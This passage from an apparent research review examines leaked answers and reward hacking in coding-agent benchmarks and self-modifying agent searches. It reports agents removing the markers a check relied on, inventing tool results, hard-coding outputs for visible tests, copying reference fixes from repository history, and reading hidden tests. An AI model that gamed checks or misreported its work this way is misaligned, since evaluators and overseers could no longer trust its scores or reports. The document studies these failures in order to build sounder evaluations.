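Leaked answers are easiest to check for in the issue text. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that 37 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 7%, had a direct solution in the issue description or in the discussion below it. Agents normally receive only the description, so they would have to get any solution that appears only in the discussion some other way.

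### What models remember about Verified

OpenAI, which helped build SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The faulty tests are also useful for detecting the contamination.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation detail; in 18.8%, they checked behaviour that was not in the task description; and 5.1% had other problems. These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the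 500.

An agent can pass a test for an unstated detail through luck, a good guess from the surrounding code, or prior exposure to the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

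Later scores raise the same suspicion. If Mythos 5's 95.5% on Verified covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 22 and must have solved at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. The engineers may have been too strict in judging tasks flawed, but memorisation is an obvious alternative explanation. The score may also exclude some tasks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened Verified for signs of memorisation when it released an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of that model's headline score.

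OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identifier alone. GPT-5 could see the reference patches, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the answers before, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI does not say for how many tasks they reproduced this material.

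*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tried to measure the effect by giving models only the issue text, without the repository. The models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that the same study found up to 53% accuracy for files from outside the benchmark, so much of the success must come from clues in the issue or general knowledge of popular projects. A similar test in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found a wider gap, with models six times better at finding the edited files on SWE-Bench Verified than on comparison tasks.

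In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories but left the bugs in place. Their system rewords the issue, consistently replaces the project's own names (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reorders definitions within files and rewrites the code around the bug. A translator changes the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, and the hidden tests stay the same.

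| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change in points | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 300 Verified tasks with most evidence of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 | 8% |

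New names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one before submitting the same patch.

The drop is probably an upper bound on how much remembered fixes contribute, at least for the recall this disguise prevents, because the new names also hide what a model legitimately knows about Django. An engineer who had used Django for years would also be slower in the disguised version.

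The last row of the table is a check on whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder. The unchanged pass rate is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because it represents just 19 solved tasks. If GPT-5.4-mini had lost the same share of its successes as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small. The effort figures are more convincing, because the disguise made the model take 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks, as we would expect if it was familiar with the older repositories and not the newer ones.

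### How much scores fall on fresh tasks

A model cannot have memorised a fix written after its training ended, so SWE-rebench, built by the company Nebius, collects new tasks automatically. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) filtered about 450,000 pull requests down to 21,336 working tasks from 3,468 Python repositories. The SWE-rebench leaderboard compares each task's date with each model's release date and marks results that contamination could have affected.

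SWE-bench-Live, a similar collection, began with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent scored less than half as high on SWE-bench-Live as on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Verified | Newer tasks | Source of the newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in OpenHands | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench-Live, January 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
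| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |

Every model did worse on newer tasks, but contamination is only one possible reason. Verified used human annotators to judge whether issues were clear and tests correct. Badertdinov and colleagues used a model instead, and its judgments of the tests matched the annotators' only 67% of the time. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

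The Live tasks also seem to be harder. Their reference patches change 103 lines on average (the median is 24), while most fixes in Verified are small. Claude 3.7 solved 48% of the Live tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, and under 10% of those that needed changes to at least three files or to more than 100 lines. Larger fixes could account for much of the 24-point drop.

On SWE-bench-Live, Claude 3.7's success rate showed no clear trend with issue date, whereas a model that relied on memory should do worse on issues created after its training. It also solved 23.0% of the tasks from eight repositories that SWE-bench had used and 18.9% of the rest. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* treats this difference as a sign of overfitting to those repositories, but with 216 tasks in the smaller group, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so it could be due to chance.

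Comparing an agent with its successor on Verified alone can make a small or uncertain improvement look like a clear gain, as the two DeepSeek versions suggest. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than its predecessor on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the March–April tasks. It scored 2.6 points higher on another fresh set, from January 2025, so it may have improved a little.

### Later commits and the open network

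In 2025, researchers discovered that agents working on SWE-bench Verified tasks could see commits made after the issue. According to Feedbagel's *SWE Bench Verified Evaluation Loopholes Allow Agents to Access Future Repository State*, a summary of their report, agents had looked up commits that contained the fix or a detailed approach to it. The benchmark's maintainers, who thought they had already removed the later history, patched the fault. Mainly newer models seem to have exploited it. Dan and colleagues note that the same problem later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro.

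Looking up an answer, unlike remembering one, leaves a trace in the agent's log, so researchers can count how often it happens. While revising Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks, or about two-thirds. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark, reports a larger effect. When its developers blocked leakage, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

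SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, closes these routes in several ways:

- The containers no longer include the history that held the fixes.
- While the agent works, it can connect only to the server that runs its model.
- The evaluator applies the agent's patch to a fresh container and runs the tests there, so no other change the agent made can affect the grade.
- Engineers rewrote 18 instructions that revealed details of the solution or the tests, and dropped four more tasks with that flaw.

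The network rule was necessary. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the repository it was supposed to fix.

Scores nonetheless went up. On the first version, frontier models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February but withdrew that advice in July, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. On V2, the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4%.

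Scores rose mainly because the repairs removed obstacles to correct solutions. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier system had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Closing leaks lowers scores, so the size of either effect can't be determined from the overall rise.

Models may still remember V2's fixes, which were public before the tested models existed. Dan and colleagues list this as a limitation. The repairs may make memory less useful, however, because a model that remembers an unstated requirement loses its advantage once the instruction states it.

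### What self-modification adds

A fixed model brings the same memories to every version of its harness. If it remembers the fix for a fifth of the tasks, parent and child both benefit, and it is tempting to assume that the benefit disappears when we subtract one score from the other. A simple model shows when it does. Let m be the share of tasks whose fix the agent can recall or find, a the share of the other tasks that it can work out, and h the chance that the harness turns a correct solution into a valid patch. Then

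score = h × [m + (1 − m) × a]

On fresh tasks with no leaks, m is zero and the score is h × a. The numbers below are invented.

| What the harness edit improves | Score with leaks | Measured gain | Gain on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving: a rises from 40% to 60% (m = 20%, h = 100%) | 52.0% → 68.0% | 16.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Reliability: h rises from 50% to 90% (m = 20%, a = 40%) | 26.0% → 46.8% | 20.8 points | 16.0 points |
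| Access to answers: m rises from 20% to 50% (a = 40%, h = 100%) | 52.0% → 70.0% | 18.0 points | 0 |

Contamination makes an improvement in problem-solving look smaller than it is, because the agent was already getting credit for the tasks it remembered. In the disguised repositories, more than 80% of the extra actions went to exploring the code, so a better search tool, for example, may look nearly useless on a repository the model already knows.

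When a model remembers fixes for benchmark tasks, an improvement in the agent's reliability looks larger than it is, because it helps the agent apply a remembered fix as much as one it has worked out. Several of the DGM's and SICA's edits were of this kind, such as adding a tool that replaces text precisely. Their gains were probably real, but might have been smaller on tasks the model had not seen.

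The most serious problem is that a harness edit might give the agent better access to answers. It might lead the model to recall what a project's later releases contained, or send it to a place where the fix is available. The score then rises, the acceptance rule keeps the edit, and every descendant inherits it. Researchers cannot tell this edit from a useful one by comparing scores on the same tasks.

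HGM's gain on SWE-Bench Pro was large but hardly carried over to two other benchmarks. This is consistent with leaked answers, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same result. If the search ran with the original repository history or network access, repeating the final evaluation without either would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The clearest documented case of agents finding stored answers in a self-improvement loop comes from contract analysis rather than repository work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept the versions that scored well. In early runs, the agents scored 47 out of 47 by copying the expected answers from result files that previous evaluations had left in their workspaces. In a clean sandbox, the same agent scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%).

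The sandbox also took away the agent's tools, so some of the 32-point difference may reflect that loss. But the agents certainly copied answers. One wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly, and the agents also passed a case that no honest analysis could pass, because its answer key mistakenly called an ordinary full stop a fatal compliance violation. Wahi saw the same thing across six sets of tests, where agents with access to cached answers always scored 100% and runs without that access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. He now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

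In those runs, the agents found the files without having inherited a habit of looking for them. The loops also generated three prompt edits that told the agent to read files or run commands, but an automatic check rejected all three. If the check had accepted them, later versions could have inherited instructions that led them to the answers. Such a check would not work for a coding agent, which has to read files and run commands to do its job.

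Answers can also leak through records that the loop legitimately keeps. The DGM shows hidden tests to the model that proposes its edits. An agent that remembers past repairs may get the same task again a few versions later and reuse its earlier patch, or a note on why the tests rejected it. Blocking access to the network and the repository's history does not prevent these leaks, because the information comes from the experiment itself.

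Agents can pick up security faults from a benchmark as well as leaked answers. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that tampered tasks can, in some conditions, leave such faults in evolved agents, and that the faults often persist after further evolution on clean tasks.

### The remedies and their costs

Fresh tasks are the most direct protection against memorized answers. A public leaderboard needs a constant supply of them, because each new model's training data may include the previous months' tasks. By June 2026, the *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) had grown to 860 tasks, with a new set every month. Each set is small, which makes its scores less precise. A score of 50% on 110 tasks, for example, has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

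Self-modification experiments have an advantage because their model usually stays fixed. The model cannot memorize tasks newer than its training data, however long the search lasts. Researchers could use an older model and pool many months of newer tasks, though they would still have to keep the agent from finding the fixes online or in the loop's records.

Another option is to write tasks that have no published solution. DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 public repositories, but no project ever merged the changes they require, and its checks are handwritten. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also uses original tasks written by experts. Writing such tasks takes a lot of skilled labour, since just reviewing and repairing Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours. Once the developers publish the tasks and their solutions, later models can train on them too.

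Private repositories keep the fixes out of public training data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, prefers them partly because agents can keep the tools they would use in real work. But an agent could still find the fix if it can reach the company's own records. Superconductor, which built a benchmark from its own merged changes, identified 12 runs in which agents looked for the original pull request. Outsiders also cannot inspect private tasks, and the audits of Verified and Pro show that such inspections can find many faults.

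Removing history and blocking the network take less work, and V2 shows that they are effective against retrieval. Both make the task less realistic, because engineers read old commits to learn why code looks as it does, look up documentation, and install packages. Cursor deletes the whole history and restores it only for scoring, whereas Superconductor keeps the commits from before the task. Cursor also lets agents download packages from approved registries. V2 allows no downloads while the agent works, and some agents forged the packages they were missing. An approved registry is more convenient, but it might carry a later release of the project that contains the fix.

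Evaluators can reuse existing tasks, including the 500 in Verified, by disguising the repositories. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, this multiplied input tokens by 2.4 to 3.6, a large increase for a search that needs thousands of attempts. Disguising the tasks only when comparing the first agent with the last would use fewer tokens. If the last agent's gain over the first is smaller on the disguised tasks, familiarity with the code explains part of the original gain.

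Researchers can also check finished patches for signs of memorization. *SWE Atlas* scores how similar each passing solution is to the reference patch, with 1 meaning identical. On its test-writing tasks, the summary scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were between 0.08 and 0.16, so the models were evidently not reproducing whole solutions from memory. *Cross-Context Verification* checks whether a model gives the same answer in several isolated sessions, on the theory that reasoning varies more than recall. Neither test would reliably catch a model that remembered only which file to edit. Both could also mistake reasoning for recall when a one-line bug has one obvious fix that every competent agent would write.

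Most of these protections apply while an agent works on a benchmark task. In a self-modifying system, they must also apply while the agent reads its logs and edits its harness, because an answer saved in the harness goes into the sealed container with the agent.

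## Whether agents pass without doing the task

A patch can pass without fixing the problem, even when the answers are hidden from the agent, because tests can miss unfinished work. An agent that can interfere with the scoring may pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

### A perfect score in the DGM

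In a side experiment with the DGM, the Claude model inside the agent sometimes wrote out a command and its output as ordinary text, without running anything, when conversations grew long. In one log that Zhang and colleagues published, it reported that six Django tests had passed, though it had never run them. The invented results stayed in the agent's context, and according to Sakana AI, the agent later treated them as proof that its code worked.

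Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to fix this fault. Instead of using the resolve rate, they scored agents from 0 to 2 for inventing no tool calls and using real tools throughout, and averaged the scores over three SWE-bench tasks. The check relied on markers that the harness logged whenever a real tool ran.

After 150 iterations, one version scored 1.67 by reducing how often the model invented tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers that the check relied on, against explicit instructions. The check no longer found anything wrong, even though the model could invent tool calls as freely as before.

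This was not visible in the score, and a search that simply returned its highest-scoring agent would have returned this one. Zhang and colleagues noticed because the DGM records every change in a lineage, so they could read the edit that had produced the perfect result.

The agent could not see the checking code while it edited itself. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when they left that code visible, but they give no figures. The failure is also fairly unusual, because part of the measurement system was inside the program the agent could rewrite. In the main coding runs, the agent could not reach the tests, which rules out this kind of tampering, but bad work can still pass intact tests.

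### Programs that pass only the tests they can see

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a test score can overstate the work behind it. Each of their 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole program, from a JSON parser (1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, each covering one feature. The evaluator then runs held-out tests, 93 on average, that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query may need all three. The specification already requires everything in the held-out tests, so a correct program should pass both sets. The measure is

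gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they often did far worse on the held-out tests. Claude Code's gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method around it. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21.

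Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, which seems too broad. The term does fit their clearest case, in which an agent asked for a C compiler delivered a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs for them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. But such deliberate exploits were rare, and far more often an agent had built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database built this way passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones, but an agent that honestly attempted the task and wasn't good enough at designing databases would leave the same gap.

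One of their experiments supports this second reading. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had probably lacked only the incentive there. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so these failures are hard to attribute to gaming.

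SWE-bench hides its tests while the agent works, so the agent cannot fit its patch to them directly. But the tests check only some of what the patch should do. If SpecBench's results carry over, this incomplete coverage matters least for the small fixes that make up most of SWE-bench Verified and more for tasks that span a codebase.

Held-out tests were less revealing in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents programming-contest problems in an environment that was easy to game. A language model that read the solutions was highly effective at recognising clear cases of gaming, and held-out tests added very little. The difference may be because contest problems are short and have few features to combine.

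### Unearned passes on existing benchmarks

SpecBench and EvilGenie were designed to expose gaming. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five ordinary benchmarks, including the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, to see how much gaming occurs there. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not show the ability the task was supposed to test. They count an unearned pass as a confirmed violation only if there is also evidence of a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. One model judged each run, a second challenged the verdict, and another settled any disagreement.

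An agent can pass undeservedly because the grader is faulty or because the agent behaves badly. One agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. The grader wrongly gave it full credit. In another task, the instructions disclosed the first six characters of the answer, and the agent chose an arbitrary calculation whose output happened to begin with them. Luo and colleagues counted that as a violation.

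The table shows confirmed violations on SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts if any passing attempt at it contained a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the violations involved copying the reference solution from the repository's history. The runs in the table differed in their harnesses and in whether the history and the network were reachable, so the rise and fall in violations may not reflect changes in the models' honesty. For this reason, Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment. They also checked whether the fall came from tasks dropping out of the comparison, which could happen if a newer model stopped cheating on a task and then failed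 it. Of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%, so this effect explains little of the decline.

The automatic judging appears reasonably sound. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the automatic verdict matched their label on all 31. Those were presumably the easier cases, so the accuracy of the automatic verdict on disputed runs is unknown.

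In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at Cursor, used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which runs had passed. The audit attributed 63% of the successful fixes to looking up the answer. When Jain blocked access to the repository history and most of the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The score fell by only 14 points, although looked-up fixes had made up about 55 points of it. If Opus kept all the passes it had worked out for itself, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had previously looked up. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, about two-thirds of the copied tasks were still solved. Agents evidently copy answers to many problems they can solve, so the frequency of cheating is a poor guide to how much it distorts a score. The distortion also varies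 widely between models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one.

Jain found that attempts to cheat became more frequent when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points in the stricter environment at its highest effort setting, compared with 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lowest. If a self-modifying agent edits its harness only to make itself more persistent, it might therefore cheat more, even though the edit contains no instruction to cheat. Such edits are common, and one example was the DGM's rule of starting again after an empty patch.

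Auditors can also mistake honest runs for cheating. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) check whether the evaluation exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that reads a hidden file but does not use it passes their audit. Among runs they had preselected as suspicious, they confirmed a misleading score in 23 of 106 on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of 130 on SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, where they did not preselect runs, they confirmed 5 of 111. These are probably undercounts, because the method missed about a quarter of the cases on a set of science tasks with known labels.

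Shao and colleagues also found misleading scores that involved no strategy by the agent. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission. A search over harnesses would treat that score as a real improvement and base its next generation on an agent that had submitted nothing.

### Repairing a task

An evaluator who finds a shortcut can close it, but it is hard to know whether the repair worked. For three tasks, Luo and colleagues checked each repair by repeating the recorded exploit. They then let agents make new attempts at the task and audited any new passes the same way as before.

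In the first task, from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent had found the fix in the repository's history. Once the history was gone, the recorded exploit failed and new attempts produced legitimate passes. In the second, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct from its parts. Because they had found it in different places, blocking individual addresses would not have helped, so Luo and colleagues cut off the network. Only one of nine new attempts then passed. The task was still solvable, but much harder than it had seemed from the earlier scores.

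The third task shows why repeating the old exploit is not enough to test a repair. The repair blocked the agent's original route, and the repeated exploit failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. After Luo and colleagues removed the copy, two models made a further round of attempts, in which one attempt passed legitimately and none accessed the test. Three tasks are too few to show how often repairs fail in this way, but they do show that a self-modification experiment should not assume a leak is closed because one agent can no longer use it, since the search will produce dozens of agents that behave differently.

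Evaluators can also review passing solutions instead of changing the task. Shetty and Jain (2025) do this on GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make code run faster. When a patch passes the tests, GPT-5 compares it with an expert's patch and a written definition of a real improvement, and a majority of several votes decides whether it counts. This catches tricks that nobody foresaw, but it relies on a model's judgement.

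### Five flagged trials in the Meta-Agent Challenge

The Meta-Agent Challenge is closer to a self-modification experiment, because its agents spend hours building other agents and testing them against a score. After each trial, an auditing agent running Claude Opus 4.6 checked the code and logs for signs of cheating. It flagged five of the 117 trials. The flagged behavior did not raise the test score in any of the five, because the agents could not access the answers or the test set.

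GPT-5.3-Codex produced at least three of the flagged trials, on AIME, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Each was the worst of its three runs in that domain. On SWE-bench, the flagged run scored 6.0%, while the other two scored 41.2% and 40.8%. Cheating may have taken time away from building a good agent, or the model may have cheated because the work was already going badly, but three runs are too few to tell which.

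*The Meta-Agent Challenge* also tested the auditor. Models nearly always refused when asked outright to attack the evaluation, so the test instead used eight trials in which the agent under construction had no working access to a language model, which left hardly any honest way to succeed. Seven of the trials produced rule violations, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight. The violations may have been blatant, so this result is little evidence that the auditor would catch a subtle one.

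The agents cheated in five of 117 trials under ordinary conditions, but in seven of eight when they could not succeed honestly. A long search may gradually move towards the second situation, as the easy improvements run out and the pressure for a higher score stays the same.

### Whether selection favours cheating

In theory, cheating must become more common down a lineage, because a search keeps the versions that score well, cheating raises scores, and children inherit their parents' code. A cheat is also hard to remove, because a child without it scores worse than its parent.

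The SpecBench compiler illustrates both steps. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the program with stored outputs instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests. To be selected again, the real compiler would have had to gain 44 percentage points on the visible tests.

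An equation from evolutionary biology, due to George Price, shows what the argument assumes. Let g be the share of tasks on which a version gets credit it has not earned, and w the number of children it has. With bars for averages over the parents, the average rate of cheating changes from one generation to the next by

Δḡ = Cov(w, g) / w̄ + E[ w × (g_child − g_parent) ] / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of the edits. Suppose one version never cheats and another cheats on 20% of tasks, so the average is 10%. If the cheating version has three children because it scores higher, the other version has one, and the children behave like their parents, the average rises to 15%. If the selection score exposes the cheating and the numbers of children are reversed, the average falls to 5%. Selection therefore increases cheating only if cheating raises the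 score used to choose which versions have children.

Agents often pass a benchmark without doing the task. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix to *SpecBench*, followed agents as they optimised GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The visible measure was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the real goal was faster training of a complete model. Between step 10 and step 100, the gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 to 57.8 points. Training can produce the same effect. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model in training at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. They became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar jump, and they traced the increase to the repository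 history.

These cases involve repeated edits to one program or to a model's weights. There is much less evidence about a lineage of agents, and the best available example suggests the opposite.

### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent designed to improve code for machine learning and similar tasks. In one eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The team, which shares members with the SpecBench team, then tested three versions of the agent on kernel optimisation, a type of task that had not been used to select rewrites.

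The test used 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a model to train with it. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but kept less than half of that speedup in real training, or crashed there. The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, the last one accepted. The rate was also 39% for a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

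The most likely explanation is how AIDE² chose its versions. While working on a task, an agent saw only a public score, but the system accepted rewrites based on a private score from data the agent never saw. A version that fitted its solutions too closely to the public score would tend to do badly on the private one, and no later versions would be built from it. About a quarter of the scored rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. In terms of Price's equation, selection on the private score could have made the first term negative.

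The edits may also have contributed directly. In version 85, every prompt for new code includes a reminder that a hidden test will score the result and that the solution should generalise. A related experiment in the *SpecBench* appendix suggests that such reminders are unreliable. When agents reviewed their own progress for signs of gaming after each score improvement, reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. Version 85 also added a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores, but the rule never changed a choice.

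Version 85 also patched one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired a broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. The repair may well be correct, but it means the agent's code could alter its own scoring. The DGM agent that got a perfect score had abused the same kind of access.

The result comes from one lineage and one type of task, which limits how far it generalises. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine pairs out of 38. That is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, which would be about 11 points if the pairs were independent. The measure does not require intent, and a kernel that never becomes faster cannot count as reward hacking, so an agent that achieved fewer speedups would appear to hack less. A fixed research agent with a stronger model wrote all the rewrites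 in that run, so the result applies to agents under selection, not agents that edit themselves.

A private test penalises a solution that fits only the public test, but not a copy of the reference fix, which passes every test that the original passes. This further limit matters most for repository-level tasks. Most of the confirmed violations on SWE-Bench Pro were copies of this kind. If agents can access the reference fix, selection on hidden tests should favour those that find it, and the first term of the equation is positive again. The AIDE² result therefore gives some reason to expect less overfitting to visible tests in a well-designed search, but no reason to expect less copying.

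### Cheating that spreads through shared records

Agents might also learn to cheat from the records of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

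Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases, but 94% of agents who saw a record of a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Behavior differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

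None of these agents edited a harness or had descendants, so the experiments do not test inheritance. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. In the closest thing to a test of inheritance, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the rate was only 39%. Most of the effect therefore depended on having the earlier conversation in view.

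Self-modifying systems often keep the earlier conversation. The DGM, Group-Evolving Agents and Meta-Harness all feed old logs back into the search. In those logs, a cheat with a high score beside it would look much like the accepted cheats in Vaid's records. Nobody has tested whether the effect carries over, but if it does, experimenters would have to delete a dishonest version's logs as well as the version itself.

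## How to run an evaluation that separates the explanations

Suppose a self-modifying agent raises its score from 40% to 46%. It may have become better at repairing software and at editing its own code, but the gain could also come from a search with a fixed editor, extra attempts, lucky selection, leaked fixes or cheating. Separating these explanations requires several comparisons within one experiment. Most of the necessary controls already exist, but in different studies.

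### Dividing the tasks

The experimenters first divide the tasks into update, selection and evaluation sets, each from different repositories, so that familiarity with one project does not raise the final score. The evaluation tasks should also be newer than the model's training data, so the model cannot have memorized the fixes.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, separates selection from evaluation on a modest scale, using 48 tasks to screen candidates and 128 to confirm the results. With this split, an agent selected by luck no longer inflates the published score, though the search may still have discarded a better one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* recommends testing every candidate on a small set and re-testing only the most promising ones on a larger set. Re-testing the top fifth is estimated to require half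 as much evaluation as using the larger set throughout.

### The agents to compare

The simplest comparison is with a frozen copy of the starting agent. Zhou and colleagues specify that the copy should have the same observations, tools, budget and chances to repair its work as the evolving agent, but keep none of the changes.

The experimenters should score this copy again alongside the final agent, not reuse its original score. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran three series in which they scored a frozen agent four times on the same 40 single-file coding tasks. Its score varied by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points within the three series. To allow for this, they subtract the frozen agent's change from the updated agent's change, and count only a difference larger than the frozen agent's range. But in the first series the frozen agent's score fell by its full range of 7.5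 points between the first and last runs, so an updated agent that gained a single task (2.5 points) would have passed the test. Averaging several scores of the frozen agent would be safer than relying on the first and last.

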